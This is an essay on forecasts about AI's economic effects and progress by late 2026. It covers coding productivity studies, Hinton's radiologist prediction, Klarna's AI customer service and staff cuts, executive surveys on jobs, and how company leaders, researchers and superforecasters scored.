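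In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and found that AI sped developers up by 6% on average. The gain was 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially, and 25% for the developer it helped most. If that holds up, programmers have some idea of where AI will help them, even though they misjudge how much.

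### Measurements from 2026

Programmers now report much larger gains. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but does little for the project.

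METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the trial was measuring a slowdown that month. The respondents and the trial's participants were mostly different people doing different work, so both results could be true.

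Company records don't rely on memory. They usually count pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April. They estimate that engineers who adopted agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with a range of 14.5% to 33.7%. Engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them, though a busy week could increase both tool use and merges. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their study.

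In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so conditions were close to ideal. Output per engineer did not come close to doubling until April 2026, the tenth month. Engineers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and about 50% more as they kept using it. Other changes at the company may explain the rest of the increase.

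Most of the gain came in codebases started since 2022, and there was almost none in older ones. This fits the 2025 trial, where AI did badly in large, mature projects, and suggests that newer tools still had this weakness.

METR has since found a way to run a trial without making anyone give up AI. In a pilot published on 30 November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight working hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast and saved 45% of the time compared with people already using a strong model.

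Merging 24% more changes in the same hours means spending 19% less time on each, and merging 50% more means spending 33% less. So in early 2026, AI probably saved regular users roughly a fifth to a third of the time they spent on each code change. Newer models should save more, and a reasonable guess for ordinary coding in December 2026 is a third to a half for a mix of programmers. Multiplying the early-2026 speedups by the 1.8 from METR's pilot would give well over half, but that is too high for most work, because the pilot's task had a clear score and current models are especially good at such tasks. Some of the heaviest users may still save much more than a half. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they merged work that AI judges estimated would take an engineer more than 24 hours without AI,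 up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less.

### From a faster task to a cheaper program

Much less of the time saving has reached working software, which is what buyers pay for. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of code, meetings and assignments at 718 firms up to March 2026. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of assignments they completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also found no sign that assignments had grown larger.

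The extra code had piled up in review. Reviewers took longer to check each change, wrote more comments and sent a larger share back for revision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the code than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Code quality there doesn't seem to have suffered, since engineers reversed or repaired no more changes than before. But according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, the analytics company Faros AI studied data from 22,000 developers at other firms and found that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output.

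Some drawbacks of coding agents may appear only later, when someone has to change the program. In the experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used agents were more likely to get a task right at first, but they understood the resulting code less well and were no more accurate at extending it afterwards. They still preferred working with the agents.

AI companies themselves may be getting much more out of the tools. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer implies for its researchers' total output. If coding was half of a researcher's job and AI didn't speed up the other half, then by a standard economic formula the gain in output is the square root of the increase in code, or about 2.8-fold. But in METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a finished task when they could use AI. If AI lengthens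 Anthropic's code as much, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain in output is about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5-fold, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which is based on results rather than code. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (range 1.1 to 2.9 times), and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers have early access to the best models and work in a field where many results are easy to score, so most software firms should expect a smaller speedup.

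If an ordinary firm's engineers finish 12% more work, which is Chen and Stratton's upper limit, each finished piece costs 11% less, before the company pays for the AI. For an engineer who costs $2,000 a day, the extra work is worth $240 a day, so a company that spends more than that on tools for each engineer loses money on this measure. OpenAI's median researcher uses ten times as much AI, $2,400 a day at list prices. The limit is an average over whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, and it comes from the firms' first months with agents. It could rise if firms find faster ways to review code, but as of early 2026, a large saving in programmers' time had made finished software at most about a tenth cheaper.

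## Forecasts of jobs replaced: radiologists, customer service and whole firms

AI can save time on a task without replacing any workers, but some insiders have predicted that it would replace whole occupations. The most famous of these forecasts, about radiologists, is now ten years old.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, and later won a Nobel Prize. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He said people should stop training them. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, but thought there were "plenty of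 radiologists already".

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his recommendation to stop training people. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the recommendation also depended on hospitals, regulators and patients, about whom he knew much less. Nobody on stage objected, including two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton. Gans admits that he found the argument compelling at the time.

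The advice made sense if the forecast was right, because American radiologists often spend five or six years in specialist training. Someone who began in 2016 would have finished in about 2021 or 2022, around the end of Hinton's five-year forecast. A trainee physician wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

People who ignored Hinton's forecast and became radiologists have had good job prospects. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in the spring of 2026, and 1,470 of those had been open for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

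Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Gans gives a figure of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, which is consistent if it refers to the year before. US consumer prices rose by about 36% between 2015 and 2025, so pay has grown by something like 10–20% in real terms. Even that rise is hard to reconcile with a collapse of the profession.

### What the software can do

The software has improved a lot, but for years each improvement addressed only one narrow question. Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes, explains that most radiology models look for a single finding in one kind of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. To cover even a modest part of a day's work with software, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models and know which question to put to each. So Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong even about reading images.

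The ten-year version of Hinton's forecast has done better. Knowable Magazine wrote in 2026 that radiologists now have a "silicon-based colleague" that matches or exceeds their performance, and called radiology medicine's hot spot for AI. That isn't quite the same as doing better than radiologists, because software that equals a doctor at finding nodules may still miss something it wasn't set to look for. But if we count only the reading of scans, Hinton may have been about five years early.

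One reason there are more radiologists is that diagnosis takes up, according to Gans, only about a third of their time. They spend the rest overseeing scans, discussing results with other doctors, changing how technicians carry out the scans, and teaching. If software did all the diagnosis, each scan would take a third less of a radiologist's time, and hospitals would need the same number of radiologists once they did 50% more scans.

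Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. If the total number of scans grew by the same amount, perfect, free diagnostic software introduced in 2018 would have left hospitals needing about 17% fewer radiologists in 2025 than in 2018, because 1.25 times as many scans would each have taken two thirds of the time. That would have been painful, but hospitals would still have needed most of their radiologists. AI also creates some of the demand, because tools that make scans cheaper and faster encourage doctors to order more.

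The real software saves far less than a third of a radiologist's time. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, co-founded a company whose tools write the conclusions section of radiology reports. He says they save a radiologist close to an hour a shift, and he has no reason to understate the figure because he sells the product.

Rules and liability also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A company that retrains an approved model has to get it approved again. Private insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because a faulty program could go unnoticed and harm many more patients than one careless doctor would. It is also unclear who would be liable if the software missed a diagnosis.

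A government could change the payment rule in a single year, and some of the jobs might then disappear quite suddenly. Forecasts of continued growth assume no such change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Knowable Magazine gives a projection of at least 26% growth over three decades, or about 0.8% a year, slightly slower than in the past ten years.

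### Hinton's correction

In 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and The Decoder reports that he also admitted overestimating the speed of change. He still thought he had the direction right, and he now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

The correction to the prediction is fair, but even if Hinton meant only image analysis, it didn't follow that people should stop training radiologists, since image analysis is only part of their job. For their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors went through what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, such as choosing the image and overruling the software. They were far from expert in deep learning, but their forecast was better than Hinton's. Jeffrey Katzenberg had the opposite gap in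 his knowledge from Hinton when he made his forecast about animation.

Gans argues that if radiologists' jobs survived despite such obvious risk, other jobs probably will too. But radiologists are protected by a licence, a payment rule that requires a human, and an ageing population that needs more of their service every year. Few jobs have all three protections, and someone who answers questions about late payments has none of them.

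### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, provides the best-documented case of AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The assistant was handling two thirds of customer chats, and Klarna expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. Fortune (2024) reported that the average conversation had fallen from 11 minutes to two, and that 25% fewer customers came back with the same problem. Shares in Teleperformance, which runs call centres for other companies, plunged.

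The figure of 700 is an estimate of how many agents Klarna would have needed to handle the same chats, not a count of people who left. A rough calculation suggests that it's reasonable. In 2025 the assistant was handling about 1.3 million enquiries a month. At the old 11 minutes each, that comes to about 238,000 hours, or nearly 1,500 people working 160 hours a month. Agents often handle two or more chats at once, which would reduce the number needed to about 700.

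The claim is less dramatic given how many people were still answering customers. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, spoke of "the few thousand human agents" that the company hired through contractors. If that meant 2,000 to 3,000 people, the assistant was doing roughly a fifth to a quarter of the work while handling about two thirds of the chats. Many of the chats that went to AI were easy (Siemiatkowski's example is a customer asking, "Hey, did I pay Klarna?"), so its share of chats, like a share of code, doesn't measure its share of the work.

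In the same interview he said that Klarna had gone too far in cutting costs. *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (The Star, 2025), which carried the interview from Bloomberg, quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna would now recruit its own agents, who could log in from home when they liked, much as Uber drivers do. He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

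Many headlines treated this as proof that AI had failed at Klarna, which went well beyond his remarks. The pilot had two human agents, and Klarna eventually wanted agents like these to replace contractors' staff. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* summarises a reply in which Siemiatkowski said that the headlines were wrong and that AI was getting more customer service work. Klarna could hire people while giving AI more work, because the assistant kept the easy questions and the company had decided that it was spending too little on human service.

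By 2026 he had turned this into a strategy. In the interview Customer Experience Dive reports, he says he expects AI to be the cheap service that everyone gets and a human to be the "VIP experience". He compares it to furniture, where factory production made people value handmade pieces more. He says customers' satisfaction with the new agents is "through the roof" but gives no number.

Siemiatkowski also says nobody lost a job when the assistant took over, because the agents worked for outside companies, which moved them to other clients. He is not well placed to know this. His claim is true only if those clients had enough work for the agents, and there will be fewer places to move people to as more clients buy similar assistants. Investors in Teleperformance evidently worried about this in 2024.

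### Cuts that lasted

Klarna went back to hiring people for customer service but did not reverse the cuts to its own staff. Stock Analysis' *Klarna Group plc (KLAR)* lists 3,422 employees at the end of 2024 and 2,907 in September 2025. Klarna (2026) reported in February that headcount had fallen 49% since the last quarter of 2022, while revenue had risen 104% and operating expenses had fallen 8%. Operating expenses per dollar of revenue therefore fell 55% in three years, or about 23% a year, more than three times the median rate in Farmer and Lafond's cost records.

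It is harder to say how much of this came from AI. Siemiatkowski often counts from about 7,000 employees in 2022 to about 3,000 now. But Klarna's own percentage implies that it had no more than about 5,700 by the last quarter of 2022, so roughly a third of the 4,000 jobs had gone within a few weeks of ChatGPT's release. Klarna's valuation had just fallen from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion, which is reason enough to cut staff. It also moved more of its operations to contractors in those years. Its headcount excludes contractors' staff but its expenses include their fees, which may partly explain why expenses fell so much less than headcount. A payments company can also usually serve more shoppers without hiring in proportion, even without AI.

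Klarna cut jobs mainly through attrition, a gentler method than the phrase "replaced by AI" suggests. It largely stopped hiring in late 2023, and about 20% of its staff left each year, according to Fortune (2025). At that rate, a company that hires nobody loses almost half its staff in three years.

Siemiatkowski's forecasts about his own headcount have become easier to score over time.

| When | Forecast for Klarna's staff | Result so far |
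|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | About 2,000, with no date | Cannot be scored |
| May 2025 | About 2,500 within a year | On course in September 2025 |
| 2026 | Under 2,000 by 2030 | Not yet due |

The first comes from Fortune (2024), which quotes him as refusing to put "a specific deadline" on it. For the second, headcount fell about 10% in the six months to September 2025, the pace he needed. He thought it "very likely" that the cuts would speed up within 12 months. He also joked that he felt like Elon Musk, always wanting to promise things for tomorrow.

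The newest forecast, which Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* put in its headline, is milder than it sounds. Klarna would go from 2,907 employees to 2,000 by the end of 2030, a fall of only about 7% a year. With 20% of staff leaving each year and no hiring, it would get there by the middle of 2027. The forecast therefore implies that Klarna will replace most of the people who leave.

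In late 2024, however, Klarna's chief executive had told Bloomberg that AI could already do all of the jobs that people do. A chief executive who believed that would have no reason to recruit customer service agents for a remote-working scheme. When he made the claim, Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he had a stake in persuading investors that AI would keep its costs low.

Snap and Block, two American technology companies, have also cited AI as a reason for layoffs, which ran into the thousands. Such announcements are weak evidence of what AI can do, since a company may cut staff because sales are poor and prefer to credit its technology. Klarna's record is better evidence because three years have passed and its revenue has kept growing with half the staff.

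### What 6,000 executives expect

Klarna is only one company, and its chief executive is unusually outspoken. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It asked how AI had affected their own firms over the past three years and what effect they expected over the next three.

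Surveying executives has some advantages over collecting public statements. Central banks ran three of the four surveys and a university ran the fourth. In the American and British surveys, staff recruited the executives by telephone, confirmed who they were and paid them nothing. The answers are confidential, so executives gain no publicity by giving a dramatic figure. Yotzov and colleagues also reason that nobody, including the people who build AI, knows enough to predict its effects in every industry, whereas each executive knows one firm quite well.

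About 69% of the firms used AI in some form. Yet more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defines as sales per employee. (An earlier summary by Yotzov and colleagues gave only "over 80%".) Averaged over all firms, AI had raised productivity by 0.29% and left employment almost unchanged.

The executives expect larger effects over the next three years, though still small ones. The researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees.

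| Expected effect of AI over three years | Executives, all four countries | Executives, United States | Employees, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Number of jobs at the firm | −0.7% | −1.2% | +0.5% |

Headlines usually compare the executives' −0.7% with the employees' +0.5%, but the employees were all American. The gap between them and American executives is 1.7 percentage points. The two groups can't both be right about the direction. Executives decide whom to hire, but employees may see new work that AI brings in before senior managers do.

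A fall of 0.7% amounts to about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028, but it would be barely noticeable at a single firm. A company with 1,000 employees, of whom 20% leave each year, has to fill about 600 vacancies in three years to stay the same size. It could cut seven jobs by leaving about one in 85 of those vacancies unfilled. British executives who expected cuts thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

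The averages hide a minority of firms that expect much larger cuts. The largest fall firms could choose in the survey was "more than 5%". 8% of firms chose it, and Yotzov and colleagues counted each of those answers as a fall of 7.5%. An executive planning to copy Klarna and halve the workforce would have ticked the same box as one planning a 6% cut. If the firms in that group actually cut 20% on average, the overall fall would be about 1.7% instead of 0.7%. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how large the cuts could be at these firms, though it does show that most firms expect little change.

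Yotzov and colleagues compared ten years of executives' one-year-ahead forecasts for their own firms with what followed, and describe the forecasts as accurate. The forecasts are informative, but in the plotted results, a firm that expected to grow 10 percentage points faster than another grew only about five points faster. Large changes tended to be about half the size forecast. The test covered ordinary growth one year ahead, and nobody can yet repeat it for the three-year AI forecasts, the earliest of which come due in early 2028.

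Executives may also be underestimating how many jobs AI will replace. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all, so most of them had probably never seen an AI agent do a day's work. In early 2025 British executives expected AI to cut their firms' employment by 0.8% over three years, but less than a year later they had raised that forecast to 1.4%.

The productivity forecast of 1.4% works out to a little under half a percentage point a year. Acemoglu's estimate for the American economy was much lower, at less than 0.1 points a year, and economists at Goldman Sachs forecast much more in 2023, at 1.5 points. The 1.4% forecast covers only existing firms. The survey leaves out the people new firms may hire because of AI, and what customers may buy with the money they save from lower prices.

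Executives' private forecasts still differ sharply from what they say in public. In private, the average executive expects to lose seven employees in a thousand. The entertainment managers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to disrupt, though not necessarily eliminate, about a fifth of film, television and animation jobs. The most dramatic public forecast came from a company that builds AI models.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

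In May 2025, two months after his forecast about code, Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that unemployment might reach 10–20%. The five-year limit is May 2030, about three and a half years away.

The forecast is hard to score because of the word "could" and because no statistical agency counts entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei has also softened it since. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that he has more recently argued that AI may transform and expand some kinds of work as well as replace them. The fairest test is probably to ignore the "could" and check whether employment of people in their early twenties in office occupations is on course to halve.

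The strongest evidence in his favour comes from payroll records. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers. They estimate that generative AI has cut employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. The estimate allows for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year, so trouble at the firm can't explain the gap.

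A shock to particular occupations could still explain the study's result. Technology companies hired a great many young programmers in 2021 and stopped when interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The study can't fully separate the effect of higher interest rates from that of AI.

Even taken at face value, the 16% fall is too slow to reach half by May 2030. It happened over about three years from late 2022, at a little under 6% a year. The rate would have to rise to about 11% a year from late 2025 to meet that date, counting the total fall from late 2022 rather than from when Amodei spoke. The 16% also applies only to the most exposed occupations, while he was talking about all entry-level office work.

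The evidence against him comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard estimate that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment as of 2024, for either individual workers or workplaces. But most firms didn't have agents yet, so this finding is only weak evidence about 2030. Evidence from freelance work is mixed. One study that Yotzov and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT cut demand for freelance writing and translation by 20–50% and raised demand for machine learning programming by 24%, though translators can't easily move into that work. AI's effects may appear among freelancers before they appear among employees, because freelancers have no contract that slows down a client's decision.

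Young workers could have lost this much employment even though nine in ten executives saw no effect on jobs, because the workers affected may be a small share of each firm's staff. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 20 of them in their early twenties and in highly exposed roles. A 16% fall in that group is about three people, or 0.3% of the workforce. If the firm hired three fewer graduates, an executive could honestly report that AI had changed nothing, and the graduates would not appear in a count of layoffs.

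As late as October 2026, Todd saw no large effect on employment across the economy, and 10% unemployment would have been obvious. But the detailed studies mostly describe 2025 or earlier, and the agents that now do much of the coding at AI companies have only recently begun to spread to other offices. A steep fall in graduate hiring that began in the second half of 2026 would not appear in any of these studies.

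## How AI company leaders score against researchers and professional forecasters

Hinton, Katzenberg and Amodei are each known for one or two forecasts, too few to show whether AI company leaders tend to predict changes too early or too late. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts from more people on more questions. He compared company leaders with AI experts, the general public, superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments such as Tetlock's) and himself.

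Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and only by a little.

### Five numerical questions

Several of Todd's numbers come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that he joined in August 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public give numerical forecasts about AI.

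| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can do, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
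| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The task length is METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

FrontierMath was Todd's biggest miss. He had expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, but it nearly reached that score more than three years early. He thinks he misread low scores. On a hard test, these tend to double at regular intervals. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% after another year and a half, but continued doubling gives 32%. He also hedged between the slower progress before 2024 and the faster progress since, and the faster trend continued.

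Todd may have been too optimistic on one question, revenue. His middle forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

Todd has some stake in the result. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype, so a finding that nearly everyone was too cautious supports his side. But the panel's organisers wrote its questions before anyone knew the answers, and he reports the forecasts that he himself got badly wrong.

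### What "six months" turned out to mean

Todd's rule of thumb was that when a company leader said "six months," the actual wait would be six to 18 months, or up to three times as long as forecast. By that rule, someone who heard a leader promise something within a year should have planned for one to three years.

The rule is easy to apply, but Todd worked it out afterwards from a period in which AI progress sped up. The leaders might have looked much worse if progress had slowed. The comparison is also rough because leaders choose their own words and topics in interviews, whereas panel members have to put a number on whatever the organisers ask.

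A bigger test will come soon, as Anthropic's leaders have forecast "powerful AI", which they describe as a country of geniuses in a data centre, by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that this was very unlikely, though he thought AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark still stood by the forecast in September 2025, about 17 months before it falls due. If Todd's rule held over so long a period, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and the end of 2029.

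### Grading "AI 2027"

The best-documented grading of a forecast is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, "AI 2027". The small group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate programming in early 2027 and surpass people at every intellectual task within about a year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's figures for 2025 and gave each one a pace. The pace is, in effect, the time the scenario allowed for a change divided by the time the change took, so 0.5 means that reality moved half as fast as the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion by June, roughly two and a half months later, but OpenAI took about six months.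 That gives a pace of about 0.4, and the graders' own figure was 44%.

Overall, they found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's leap from automated programming to superhuman AI starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to December 2027. The end of the leap moves from December 2027 to mid-2029. At the same pace, six months becomes about nine, which is well inside Todd's range.

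The overall score depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where the scenario was mostly on pace, so the mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, which gave 58–66%, because they consider computing power less central than what models can do. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, had estimated that reality was only about a month behind the scenario after six months, a pace of about 83%.

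The project raised its estimate to about 75% in July 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, gives 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Some of the change may come from a new list of questions. The August grading left out some old forecasts about computing power and the old benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. Those benchmark forecasts included a clear miss on a test of software repairs, where the scenario's forecast was 85% and the best model scored 74.5%.

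In the scenario, the largest AI company was bringing in revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

The worst score in the first grading, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up the companies' own software research, the scenario's closest thing to a forecast of labour saved. In a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo argued that the score was harsh, because the speed-up had grown about as fast as forecast but from a lower starting point than the authors had assumed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the authors thought AI already made researchers 1.2 times as fast and would make them 1.5 times as fast a year later, but the true figure went from 1.05 to 1.25. The gain was 0.2 instead of 0.3, or 67% of the forecast pace. Measured from the mistaken starting point of 1.2, the gain was only 0.05,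 or 17% of the forecast pace.

The starting estimate was too high because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. Like the programmers' own estimates in that trial, it overstated how much time AI was saving at that moment. Todd's question about the share of work done with AI doesn't test this kind of error, since it covers how often people use the tools, not how much they gain.

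Judging a forecast by pace can also make a large miss look small. According to the first grading, AI progressing at the scenario's speed would handle tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd thinks his forecast of six hours is on track. If he is right, AI will be able to do tasks only a twentieth as long as the scenario implied. Task lengths in the scenario grow faster and faster, so a twentyfold gap can amount to a delay of months on its curve.

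In the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026), Lifland explains that the authors saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for these events, so the scenario wasn't quite a prediction that they would all happen then. He adds that Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time they published. The most likely year can be well before the median. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 25% chance and spreads the other 75% thinly over later decades would consider 2027 the most likely single year but still expect a later date. On that reading, the authors should have expected a pace somewhat below 1.

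### Enthusiasts, superforecasters and researchers

Not everyone outside the companies underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025. Most found the survey through the organisers' newsletter or posts on X. They mostly worked or studied in AI, usually with five years' experience or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

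| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

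The group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than the 32% that Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, later gave for the end of 2026. Yet the group underestimated revenue by almost half. Many assumed that it would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold. Their starting figure was also several months out of date. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 did no better than the rest.

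Superforecasters did much worse on AI in an older contest. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. But both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at the scores that models went on to achieve on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Specialists had given those scores an average chance of 30%, and superforecasters 12%. Superforecasters are good at judging how slowly the world usually changes, which probably hurt them here.

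AI researchers outside the leading companies have also greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress, at least in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems, about the equations of fluid flow. The solution came 21 months after the survey instead of almost 30 years, a pace of about 17 on the AI Futures Project's scale.

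Other forecasters weren't much better. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. According to Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, the expert panel gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

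These academic researchers are also insiders, because they know the technology closely. Their forecasts on this question were decades too slow, while company leaders' forecasts were slightly too fast in general, so it isn't safe to assume that insiders are too optimistic about what AI can do.

The panel has since moved toward the optimists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers from the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Panel members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 means the technology of the century, such as electricity. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average hardly changed.

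The median expert on the panel still doesn't expect AGI until 2050. Under the organisers' definition, the system must outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all their office work and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. An AI that only just met this standard would cost more than the people it outperformed, so even a correct forecast of AGI would not by itself be a forecast of cheaper services.

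### Abilities and revenue, growth and jobs

All the successes and misses so far are about what AI can do, how much people use it or what its makers earn. The cautious forecasters have been right about growth and employment. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or jobs by now. They deserve only modest credit, because economies rarely change much in 18 months. Company leaders' boldest job forecasts, such as Amodei's about entry-level office work, aren't due yet.

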